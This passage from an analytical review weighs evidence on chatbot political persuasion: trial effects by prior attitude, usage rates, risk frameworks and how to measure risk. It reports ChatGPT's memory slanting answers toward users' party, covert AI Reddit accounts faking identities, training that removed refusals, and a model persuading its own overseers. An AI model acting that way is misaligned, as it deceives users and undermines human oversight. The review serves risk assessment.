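Judging by the overall standard errors, chance could easily explain the difference between supporters and opponents when the persuasion was unobtrusive, but not when it was open. The supporters' small response to the unobtrusive chatbot therefore doesn't show that they resisted persuasion. They encountered the argument less often, and it was weaker because the chatbot tended to acknowledge the benefits of UBI before expressing doubts. When everyone encountered a full argument, supporters moved nearly twice as far as opponents. From the eight-week results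 alone, a researcher could have mistaken a difference in exposure for a difference in how easily the two groups are persuaded.

The open conversation also does not show that supporters are generally easier to persuade, because the two sides heard different arguments, as they did in the experiments by Argyle and colleagues.

How strongly people held their prior views made no detectable difference to unobtrusive persuasion. The effect fell by 0.007 SD for each point that someone's first answers were further from the middle of the scale (interval −0.06 to 0.05). Because the average effect was only 0.034 SD, the data are compatible both with no effect on people with strong views and with an effect more than twice the average.

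There is some evidence that the open conversation had less effect on participants further from the middle of the scale. The effect shrank by 0.078 SD per point (p = 0.046), but this pattern was no longer significant when the researchers left out neutral participants (p = 0.15).

The estimate for trust is also imprecise. People who trusted the platform before treatment moved by 0.060 SD and others by 0.021, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.38). The p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.05 to 0.13 SD for the difference, so trust could have a strong effect, as in the conspiracy trials, or none.

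### How often people bring politics to a chatbot

The unobtrusive chatbot raised UBI in only 3.4 per cent of conversations, although the researchers had chosen a subject that could fit into many of them. Other issues would have given it fewer chances. Immigration came up in 0.3 per cent of conversations on the platform and abortion in 0.04 per cent. About 0.7 per cent concerned the 2026 midterm elections, then a month or two away.

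Figures from Claude, Anthropic's commercial chatbot, are similar. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analyses 250,000 conversations with Claude from one week in September. Politics, public policy or social issues came up in 5.75 per cent of American conversations, and elections or voting in 0.51 per cent. Requests for advice on whom or what to vote for made up about 0.01 per cent.

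The share of conversations about politics rises as a vote approaches. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that about 10 per cent of American conversations with Claude touched on politics on Election Day. More than 5 per cent were about elections or voting, ten times the September figure. Free Systems' *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude*, an analysis of data from April and May 2026, found a smaller increase around primary elections. In eight states that held primaries in May, the share of conversations mainly about politics rose by about a fifth relative to 22 states that voted later. Only 3 per cent of political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation.

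A small share of conversations can still involve many people. If elections came up at random in 0.51 per cent of conversations, someone who had 20 conversations would have about a 10 per cent chance of discussing them at least once, and someone who had 100 would have about a 40 per cent chance. In practice the same people probably return to the subject, so the share of users would be lower. Surveys give no clear figure. The Center for Information Technology Policy's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) cites two in which 8 and 40 per cent of American adults had used AI for election information, depending on how the question was asked.

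Prior attitudes may influence who talks to AI about politics. Velez and colleagues expect the users who raise politics to be the most politically engaged, whose views tend to be the hardest to change. If so, the average effect in a trial would overstate the effect of ordinary political conversations, because the trial also includes less engaged people who would never have started one.

But requests for advice may come from people with weaker priors. Anthropic found that users were much more likely to want help deciding in low-profile contests, such as judicial elections and ballot measures, where few voters have a settled opinion. In the Bayesian model described earlier, uncertain people change their views more in response to the same evidence. A reader commenting on the Free Systems analysis similarly argued that information may change preferences more when people ask for it, because they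 tend to ask about things they are unsure of. Neither set of usage data includes users' political attitudes, so it is not yet known which kind of user is more common.

The Shorenstein Center's *Where People Saw Voting Information for the 2026 Elections* (December 2026) concludes that most people came across voting information without looking for it. A chatbot that only responds to questions will not reach the many people who never ask, whatever their attitudes.

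People who join a field experiment are also self-selected. Velez and colleagues emailed nearly 5 million voters, and fewer than one in a thousand enrolled. Of those randomised, 52 per cent were registered Democrats and 16 per cent Republicans, compared with 39 and 31 per cent on the states' voter rolls. Participants were also more likely than voters on the rolls to have voted in 2022. The researchers could measure exposure only among people willing to use an unfamiliar chatbot for three months.

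### When the answer depends on who is asking

In trials, researchers usually decide in advance which side the AI will take. In ordinary use, a chatbot may adapt its answers to what it has learned about a person, so the person's prior attitude can affect what the chatbot says as well as how the person responds.

Researchers at Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy tested whether ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations changes the political slant of its answers. In the four days before the 2026 midterms, they recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races and recorded their politics, without passing this information to ChatGPT. A browser extension then sent political questions through each person's own account, each question twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two AI models from different companies rated every answer from −3 (favours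 Democrats) to +3 (favours Republicans) and were not given the memory setting.

Asking twice under each setting was important because ChatGPT gives a slightly different answer every time. An answer with memory and one without differed in slant by 0.12 SD more than two answers without memory did. On average, memory moved answers 0.10 SD toward the user's party.

The slant was subtle, about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale, and seemed to come from what the answers emphasised. Only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice contained an outright recommendation. These results are preliminary, and the audit did not test whether the answers changed anyone's mind. It may also miss some tailoring, since a model often has access to a user's name and approximate location even when memory is off.

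If the pattern holds, chatbots in ordinary use lean slightly toward the user's prior view, unlike those in most persuasion trials. ChatGPT did this, whereas the unobtrusive chatbot argued against everyone's prior view. People with opposing views who ask the same question would then get somewhat different answers, each closer to what they already think.

This also makes ordinary usage data hard to interpret. If Democrats who discuss the economy with a chatbot receive more favourable accounts of Democratic policies, and later express more support for those policies than other people do, the chatbot may have persuaded them or may only have reflected opinions they already held. Randomly switching memory on or off for a longer period and then measuring attitudes would separate these explanations.

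### The missing effects outside trials

Some writers argue that AI persuasion has made little visible difference despite strong results in experiments. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, argues that persuasiveness is easier to achieve than attention, and that changing a view someone already holds is harder still. Simon cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that, including the cost of reaching people, AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. This advantage is much smaller than the low cost of generating text would suggest.

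The field experiment supports the point about attention better than the point about existing views, because many participants never noticed the unobtrusive argument. But a single open conversation moved people 0.36 SD away from a position they already held, and average effects in the conspiracy trials were large among confident believers.

In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) looks for effects in elections and on social media and finds hardly any. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 midterms, about 90 per cent of it on the Republican side. But Republicans did badly, and polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. One campaign used chatbots to text voters. Only 1.7 per cent of those voters replied, and 10 to 20 per cent of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. Tadepalli also notes that none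 of the five foreign influence operations in OpenAI's first report on the subject gained a real audience.

The failure of advertisements made with AI is weak evidence about how well AI persuades in conversation. The election result also doesn't show what effect the spending had, since Republicans might have done worse without it. The texting campaign is more relevant. By its figures, about two or three in every thousand targeted voters had a sustained exchange with the chatbot, which shows that exposure was low but doesn't measure how persuasive those exchanges were.

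Tadepalli also suggests that people who volunteer for studies hold their beliefs less strongly. This is hard to reconcile with the strong preferences in the US election trial and the confident believers in the conspiracy trials. Volunteers may still be more willing to listen than other people with the same opinions.

One experiment did find strong persuasion outside a survey. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, describes how researchers in Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. The accounts changed minds more often than about 98 per cent of human users, sometimes by inventing identities such as a trauma counsellor. Linch still gives more weight to the general lack of visible effects. The forum is also unusual because its users ask for opposing arguments, so the experiment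 shows what can happen once people are already reading them.

The field experiment has the opposite limitation, since it tested one restrained chatbot on one issue that few people think about. Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on more polarised subjects. The US election trial gives this some support, since its effect was about 0.07 SD, a fifth of the effect of the open conversation about UBI.

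But people also bring up important elections more often. On Election Day, more than 5 per cent of American conversations with Claude were about elections or voting, compared with the 3.4 per cent in which the unobtrusive chatbot mentioned UBI. Chatbots may therefore have more opportunities to persuade people on prominent subjects but shift their views less each time, and an experiment on UBI cannot show which matters more.

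A company could also instruct its chatbot to raise politics more often or argue harder, but that might put users off. Even with the unobtrusive chatbot, participants rated the platform 0.12 SD more biased than the control group did and were 0.11 SD less willing to keep using it, although they sent about as many messages during the trial. Velez and colleagues also generated openly persuasive replies to some of the messages that had led the unobtrusive chatbot to mention UBI. A model trained to predict people's preferences rated the unobtrusive reply higher in 67 per cent of cases.

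## Average effects in the assessment of AI risk

AI companies and governments want to know how persuasive a model is before millions of people use it. The available experiments usually report how much a model changes participants' views on average. This average is often good enough to show which of two models is more persuasive, but it can be a poor guide to how much a model would influence a whole population or the people most open to it.

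### Persuasion in company and government frameworks

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is the company's policy for testing dangerous capabilities before it releases a model. The first version, from December 2023, covered persuasion and defined four levels of risk. A model was at the second-lowest level if its writing was about as persuasive as typical human writing, which researchers can test by comparing averages. It would reach the highest level if it could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. Researchers cannot establish this from an average effect, which can be large even if many people do not change their minds at all.

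In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework. It said it would deal with the risk through its rules for how models behave, limits on the use of its products in political campaigns, and investigations of misuse.

Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The category covers models that could cause severe harm by systematically and substantially changing what people believe and do in high-stakes situations. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, also lists harmful manipulation among the risks that developers of the most capable models should assess. The risk as listed there includes influence on large populations and on decision-makers in important positions.

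Neither definition specifies a measure. An average shift in attitude is relevant to influence on a large population, but it says little about influence on a few officials or executives, who may know far more about the subject and have more at stake than paid survey participants.

Researchers at UK AISI helped run two of the largest experiments on AI persuasion. Both used the average treatment effect as their main measure.

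### What the largest comparison averages over

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared 19 language models in three experiments in the United Kingdom. About 42,000 people took part, some more than once. The models argued for a wide range of political positions, using one of eight approaches such as telling stories or presenting facts. In some conversations, the model had information about the participant.

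A conversation moved attitudes by an average of 9.4 points out of 100 across all these people, positions and approaches. The effect depended partly on the model. The smallest model moved people by 1.2 points, and a March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved them by 11.8.

Prior attitude also made a large difference. People who initially disagreed with the model's position moved by 15.2 points on average. If they made up half the sample, the rest must have moved by only 3.6 points, and the overall average of 9.4 points would describe neither group well.

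The researchers also used a statistical model to predict which 500 conversations would be most persuasive, based on the language model, its training and its instructions. The table compares these with the average conversation.

| Conversations | Effect on all participants | Effect on those who initially disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 9.4 points | 15.2 points |
| Most persuasive | 15.9 points | 26.1 points |
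| Difference | 6.5 points | 10.9 points |

The gain was roughly 70 per cent for both groups. The overall averages therefore show correctly that these settings made AI more persuasive, and by what proportion, but they understate the gain in points among people who disagreed.

Judging by their titles, none of the supplement's 170 tables gives individual models' effects by prior attitude. The researchers did record participants' prior attitudes and, in the later experiments, their confidence in those attitudes, how important the issue was to them and their trust in AI. They used these answers to help the models tailor their arguments.

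Tailoring added only 0.4 points to the average effect. Hackenburg and colleagues take this as support for theories in which people differ little in how they respond to messages, because tailoring only helps if different messages work on different people. The result is good evidence that people differ little in which message works best on them, but they may still differ in how far any message moves them. If every argument moved opponents by 15 points and supporters by 4, tailoring would add nothing, even though opponents would be nearly four times as persuadable as supporters.

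### AI against human persuaders

Another way to judge a model's persuasiveness is to compare it with people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 such comparisons from seven studies with 17,422 participants. It found no significant overall difference. AI was more persuasive by an average of 0.02 SD, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09.

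The 12 estimates behind this average vary widely, and about 76 per cent of that variation reflects real differences between the comparisons rather than chance. By a rough calculation from the published figures, a new study of the same kind could easily find an advantage of a quarter of a standard deviation for either side. The comparisons also used very different tasks. In some, participants rated short vaccination messages written by GPT-3, and in another, Claude tried to influence people's answers in a quiz.

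Hölbling and colleagues tested whether the results depended on the model, the subject or whether the AI held a conversation. None of these factors had a clear effect on its own, but together they explained 82 per cent of the variation between studies. But the researchers fitted five coefficients to only 12 estimates, and they warn that the close fit may be partly due to chance.

They did not test prior attitude, and the studies' published averages would have been little help in doing so, because prior attitudes vary mostly between people in the same study. If AI did better in studies with more sceptical participants, any other difference between the studies could be the cause. A proper test would require each participant's answers.

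The search for studies ended in May 2025, and seven of the 12 comparisons used a single message. Later models did much better in conversation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, analysed 18,978 conversations in which either an AI or a human tried to change someone's mind, mostly about one of ten British policies. The AI's advantage ranged from 8.2 points over members of the public to 4.1 points over elite debaters who had practised against the AI that had beaten them. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

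This experiment also provides the best evidence on how AI's persuasive advantage over humans varies with prior attitude. The AI was 8.7 points more persuasive than humans at the 25th percentile of initial agreement with the policy, compared with 3.7 points at the 75th percentile. This difference remained highly significant after the researchers corrected for testing 14 characteristics.

The AI was more persuasive with both kinds of participant, but the size of its lead differed between them. The researchers also divided participants into 49 groups by characteristics such as age and politics, and the AI had a statistically significant advantage in 46 of them.

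The lead may shrink simply because people who already agree have less room to move. Suppose that an AI closes 18 per cent of the distance between a person's first answer and 100, and a human persuader closes 10 per cent:

| First answer | Effect of AI | Effect of human | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14.4 | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| 70 | 5.4 | 3.0 | 2.4 |

The AI is 1.8 times as persuasive in both rows, but its lead in points is much larger among people who disagree. A study could therefore report a larger lead for AI just because the study chose less popular policies.

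Knowledge of the issue was the only other characteristic that clearly mattered. The AI's lead was 7.0 points among people who knew less and 5.4 among those who knew more. This fits the researchers' explanation that AI persuades by supplying more information, since well-informed people would find less of it new. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to a human debater's message length and speed, it made about 12 and did no better than the practised debaters.

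A ranking by average attitude change may not hold for behaviour. Hackenburg and colleagues note earlier evidence that AI's effects on attitudes and on actions can be unrelated. In a further experiment, however, the AI also had a larger effect on behaviour than professional fundraisers did. Participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and the AI raised donations by an average of 17 pence, compared with 6 pence for the fundraisers. The AI increased both the share of people who gave and the average gift among donors.

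### Model rankings among supporters and opponents

Companies and regulators may care less about comparisons with humans than about whether a new model is more persuasive than existing ones. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested how persuasive seven models were with 19,145 people on two policies, a $15 federal minimum wage and lower, in-state college tuition fees for illegal immigrants.

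In the second experiment, with 6,157 people, the AI always argued against the participant's position. The table shows how many percentage points each model added to the share of people on its side, compared with a control group. The last two columns combine supporters and opponents but separate models that were simply told to persuade from those told to persuade with facts and evidence.

| Model | Opponents of the policy | Supporters of the policy | Simple instruction | Instruction to use information |
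|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2 | 11.8 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | 20.9 | 11.9 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 20.7 | 9.5 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 16.9 | 7.9 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

Grok 4 was the least persuasive model among both supporters and opponents. Claude led by about 5 points among opponents but tied with GPT-5 among supporters. The overall ranking is therefore right about the least persuasive model for both groups, but a company that used only that ranking might wrongly conclude that Claude was the most persuasive with everyone.

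Claude's lead is uncertain. On the minimum wage, where the estimates are most precise, Claude was 2.2 points ahead of GPT-5, with a margin of error of about 4 points. Its 6.0-point lead over Grok was clearly larger than chance would produce. The change in Claude's lead between opponents and supporters may not be real, because interactions are harder to estimate than average effects.

The instructions changed the models' ranking more than the audience did. GPT-5 ranked first when the researchers simply told it to persuade and last when they told it to use information. In the study of 19 models, telling models to use information had been the most effective instruction on average, 2.3 points ahead of simply telling them to persuade. The results from Chen and colleagues suggest that this average may not apply to every model. An assessment that tests a model with only one set of instructions could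 therefore rank it wrongly even if prior attitudes made no difference.

### Why the audience and the argument cannot be separated

All four models were much more persuasive with opponents than with supporters. As in the experiments by Argyle and colleagues, the two sides heard different arguments, so opponents may have been easier to persuade or the arguments in favour may have been better. Chen and colleagues add that the models may be better at arguing for positions associated with Democrats, that volunteers on the survey platform may be unusual, or that the pattern may be specific to these two policies.

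The standard errors provide some evidence on whether the effect differed between the two directions of persuasion. When researchers use this method to combine two equally precise estimates that differ by more than chance would produce, the standard error is about half the gap between them. For Claude on immigration, the standard error was 12.1 points, which implies a gap of about 24 points. Claude would then have moved about 31 per cent of opponents and 7 per cent of supporters. On the minimum wage, the standard error was only 1.4 points, so the gap was too small to distinguish from chance.

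Most of the asymmetry therefore seems to come from immigration. If AI were generally better at arguing for Democratic positions, or conservatives were generally easier to persuade, a similar gap should have appeared for the minimum wage. The experiment can't show what was different about immigration.

The comparisons between models are sounder than the comparison between audiences. The researchers randomly assigned the model, so Claude and GPT-5 argued for the same policies to similar groups of people who opposed them. The difference between the two models' effects in these groups is a fair estimate of how much more persuasive Claude was with opponents.

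But it is unclear from this design why Claude's lead disappeared among supporters, if it did. Supporters might respond less to whatever Claude does well, or Claude might be worse at arguing against these policies. The difference matters for predicting risk, because Claude would lose its lead whenever it talked to supporters in the first case, and whenever someone asked it to argue for the conservative side in the second. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to assign both arguments to both audiences, as Fisher and colleagues did with Democrats and Republicans.

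### Training a model to persuade

An assessment may also need to show whether a particular kind of training makes a model more persuasive. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, in three stages. They first trained it on web pages about conspiracy theories, which stopped it from refusing to write persuasive texts. Next they trained it on examples of persuasive arguments. Finally, they gave it pairs of arguments for the same claim and trained it to prefer the one that had changed readers' minds more.

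The researchers then randomly assigned 835 Americans to read texts written by the model after one of these stages, texts by GPT-4, or neutral texts. Participants rated their agreement with ten statements before and after reading a text about each one. Training on persuasive arguments increased the average change from 0.10 to 0.18 points on the study's scale. The final stage made no clear difference, and GPT-4's texts did no better than the neutral texts.

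These averages may not apply to everyone, because the differences between conditions depended on participants' initial attitudes (p < 0.001). The model trained on persuasive arguments outperformed the one trained only on conspiracy theories by 0.15 points among people with low initial agreement and by 0.02 among those with high agreement. If the texts argued for the statements, a ceiling effect could produce this pattern, since people who already agreed had less room to increase their agreement.

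The evidence is weak because Dalmiere and colleagues did not preregister the study and chose the detailed analysis of initial attitudes after seeing the results. They also measured initial attitude as a person's average agreement across all ten statements, which covered subjects as different as the Supreme Court and abolishing the penny. Someone who strongly agreed with five statements and strongly disagreed with the other five would count as moderate.

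Some of the reported figures also contradict each other. GPT-4 and the neutral texts produced almost identical average changes, of 0.055 and 0.056 points, yet the analysis by initial attitude shows GPT-4 ahead by 0.10 to 0.15 points among people with low, medium and high agreement. A lead of that size at every level would also appear in the average. The study therefore gives a reason to test whether training effects depend on prior attitude, but its estimates of that dependence are unreliable.

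### When an average is enough

To get from a trial to influence on a population, researchers must also consider who would encounter the AI's argument. Let a person's exposure be the chance that they encounter it, and the effect be how far it would move them if they did. The average influence per person is then:

average influence = average exposure × average effect + covariance of exposure and effect

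The covariance is calculated by multiplying how far each person's exposure is above or below average by how far their effect is above or below average, then averaging the results over everyone. It is positive if people who encounter the argument more tend to be easier to persuade, and negative if they tend to be harder to persuade.

Suppose a population consists of two equal groups, and the argument would move people in one group by 2 points and people in the other by 10. The average effect is then 6 points. Average exposure is 5 per cent in each row of the table.

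| Exposure of the group that moves 2 points | Exposure of the group that moves 10 points | Average exposure × average effect | Covariance | Average influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 2% | 0.30 | −0.12 | 0.18 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 2% | 8% | 0.30 | +0.12 | 0.42 |

A trial would find the same 6-point average effect in every case. But the AI has more than twice as much influence in the last row as in the first, only because different people encounter it.

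The average effect is therefore enough when the covariance is close to zero. This happens if the AI would move everyone by about the same amount, or if everyone is equally likely to encounter it. It also happens if exposure and effect both vary but are unrelated. A persuasion trial can provide evidence only on the first condition. The other two require data on how people use AI.

The possible error is larger when few people encounter the argument. In the US election trial by Lin and colleagues, the effect changed by about 27 per cent of its average for each SD of prior preference, which gives a rough idea of how much effects vary. Suppose that persuadability follows a bell curve with that spread. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, about 60 per cent of the treatment group encountered the argument. Even if these had been the most persuadable 60 per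 cent, the effect on them would have been only about 18 per cent larger than the average. If an argument reached only the most persuadable 3 per cent, the effect on them would be about 60 per cent larger than the average.

These are extreme cases, because exposure is unlikely to follow persuadability so closely. They also include only the variation linked to prior preference, so adding differences in trust, knowledge or habits would allow larger errors. The direction of the error in ordinary use is unknown, because the available usage data do not include people's political attitudes.

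Exposure may also vary more than persuasiveness does, as Hackenburg and colleagues argue in their study of human experts, citing research on other digital content. If one company's model is 20 per cent more persuasive than another's but a tenth as many people discuss politics with it, the less persuasive model will probably have much more influence, even though a ranking by average effect would place it lower.

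The formula measures movement toward the position the AI argues for, which can differ from the change in public opinion. An AI that moved every supporter of a policy 3 points against it and every opponent 3 points toward it would have an average influence of 3 points. If the two groups were equal in size, average support for the policy would not change.

### The case for using averages

Average effects are much easier to measure than differences between groups, which matters especially when comparing models. In the study of 19 models, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 1.25 points more persuasive than GPT-4.5, and the p-value of 0.004 implies a standard error of about 0.43 points. The standard error would double in a test of whether this lead differed between two halves of the sample. By a rough calculation, that test could reliably detect only differences of about 2.4 points or more, nearly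 twice the lead itself. If even this study was that imprecise, most companies could not expect to rank models precisely for many separate groups.

The evidence also suggests that results for separate groups would often lead to the same decision as the average. Different groups usually move in the same direction, as the theory of persuasion in parallel predicts. AI was more persuasive than humans at both ends of the range of prior attitudes that Hackenburg and colleagues compared, and Grok 4 was the weakest model among both supporters and opponents. The most persuasive settings in the study of 19 models raised persuasion by about the same percentage among people who disagreed as in the whole sample.

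Averages are also harder to manipulate than subgroup results. A company that could choose among many groups after a trial might report only those in which its model looked harmless. Committing to one comparison in advance leaves less room for this. If a company tests each new model with similar people, the same topics and the same instructions, a rising average is good evidence that its models are becoming more persuasive, even if the exact figure would differ in another population.

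### Risks that an average can miss

An AI's average effect can be small even when it severely harms a small group. If an AI moves 1 per cent of people by 50 points and has no effect on anyone else, the average effect is half a point. If answers have an SD of 25 points, detecting this average would take about 78,000 people, or about 15,000 after adjusting for each person's first answer, if it correlates at 0.9 with the final one. A trial of 2,000 people would probably be too small to detect it. If researchers knew in advance who belonged to the susceptible group, they could detect the effect with about a dozen participants from that group.

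No trial described here has found a group this susceptible, but most could not have detected one. Volunteers for online surveys may include few people who are isolated, in crisis or unusually trusting of a chatbot. Recruiting more volunteers from the same source would not solve this.

The outcome of an election depends on how many voters change sides. Suppose people vote for a candidate they rate at 50 or more, and 10 per cent of voters have ratings spread evenly between 45 and 50. Everyone else rates the candidate above 50 or below 45.

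| | Effect on voters just below 50 | Effect on everyone else | Average effect | Share of voters who change sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 3 points | 3 points | 3.0 points | 6% |
| Model B | 6 points | 1 point | 1.5 points | 10% |

Model A has twice the average effect, but Model B would win more votes. To assess this kind of risk, researchers need to know how the effect varies among voters near the dividing line, and how many such voters there are. A yes-or-no question about voting would measure the votes won in the trial, but the result would apply only to populations with a similar share of undecided voters.

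Trials can also overstate or understate risk because they make everyone talk to the AI. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that their conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, which would be hard to achieve outside a paid survey. But someone absorbed in a subject may return to it many times, and a trial with one conversation per topic would miss any effect that builds up.

### Matching the measure to the risk

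The most useful measure depends on the decision that a company or government has to make.

| Question about risk | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| Is a new model more persuasive than earlier ones? | Average effect, with the same topics and instructions and similar participants |
| Can the model change the minds of committed opponents? | Effect within strata of prior attitude, compared with a neutral conversation |
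| How far could the model shift opinion in a population? | Exposure and effect in each group, multiplied and then added up by population share |
| Could the model change the result of a close vote? | Share of voters who change sides, by starting position |
| Could the model seriously harm a small number of people? | Effects in groups thought to be at risk, recruited for the purpose |
| Could the model influence important decision-makers? | Experiments with people in similar roles making realistic decisions |

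Hackenburg and colleagues warn that a model with harmful goals could try to persuade the people responsible for checking its behaviour. There may be only a few of these people, and they would know a great deal about AI and might expect to be deceived. A model's average effect on the public's views of the minimum wage is therefore weak evidence about how they would respond.

Companies do not need all of these measures for every model. They could measure the average effect first and run more expensive tests when it rises sharply, or when they plan a product for a group that may be at particular risk. But this approach would miss a model that became much more persuasive with a small group while its average effect stayed the same. To catch that, a company would have to test the groups it was most worried about even when the average effect had not risen sharply.
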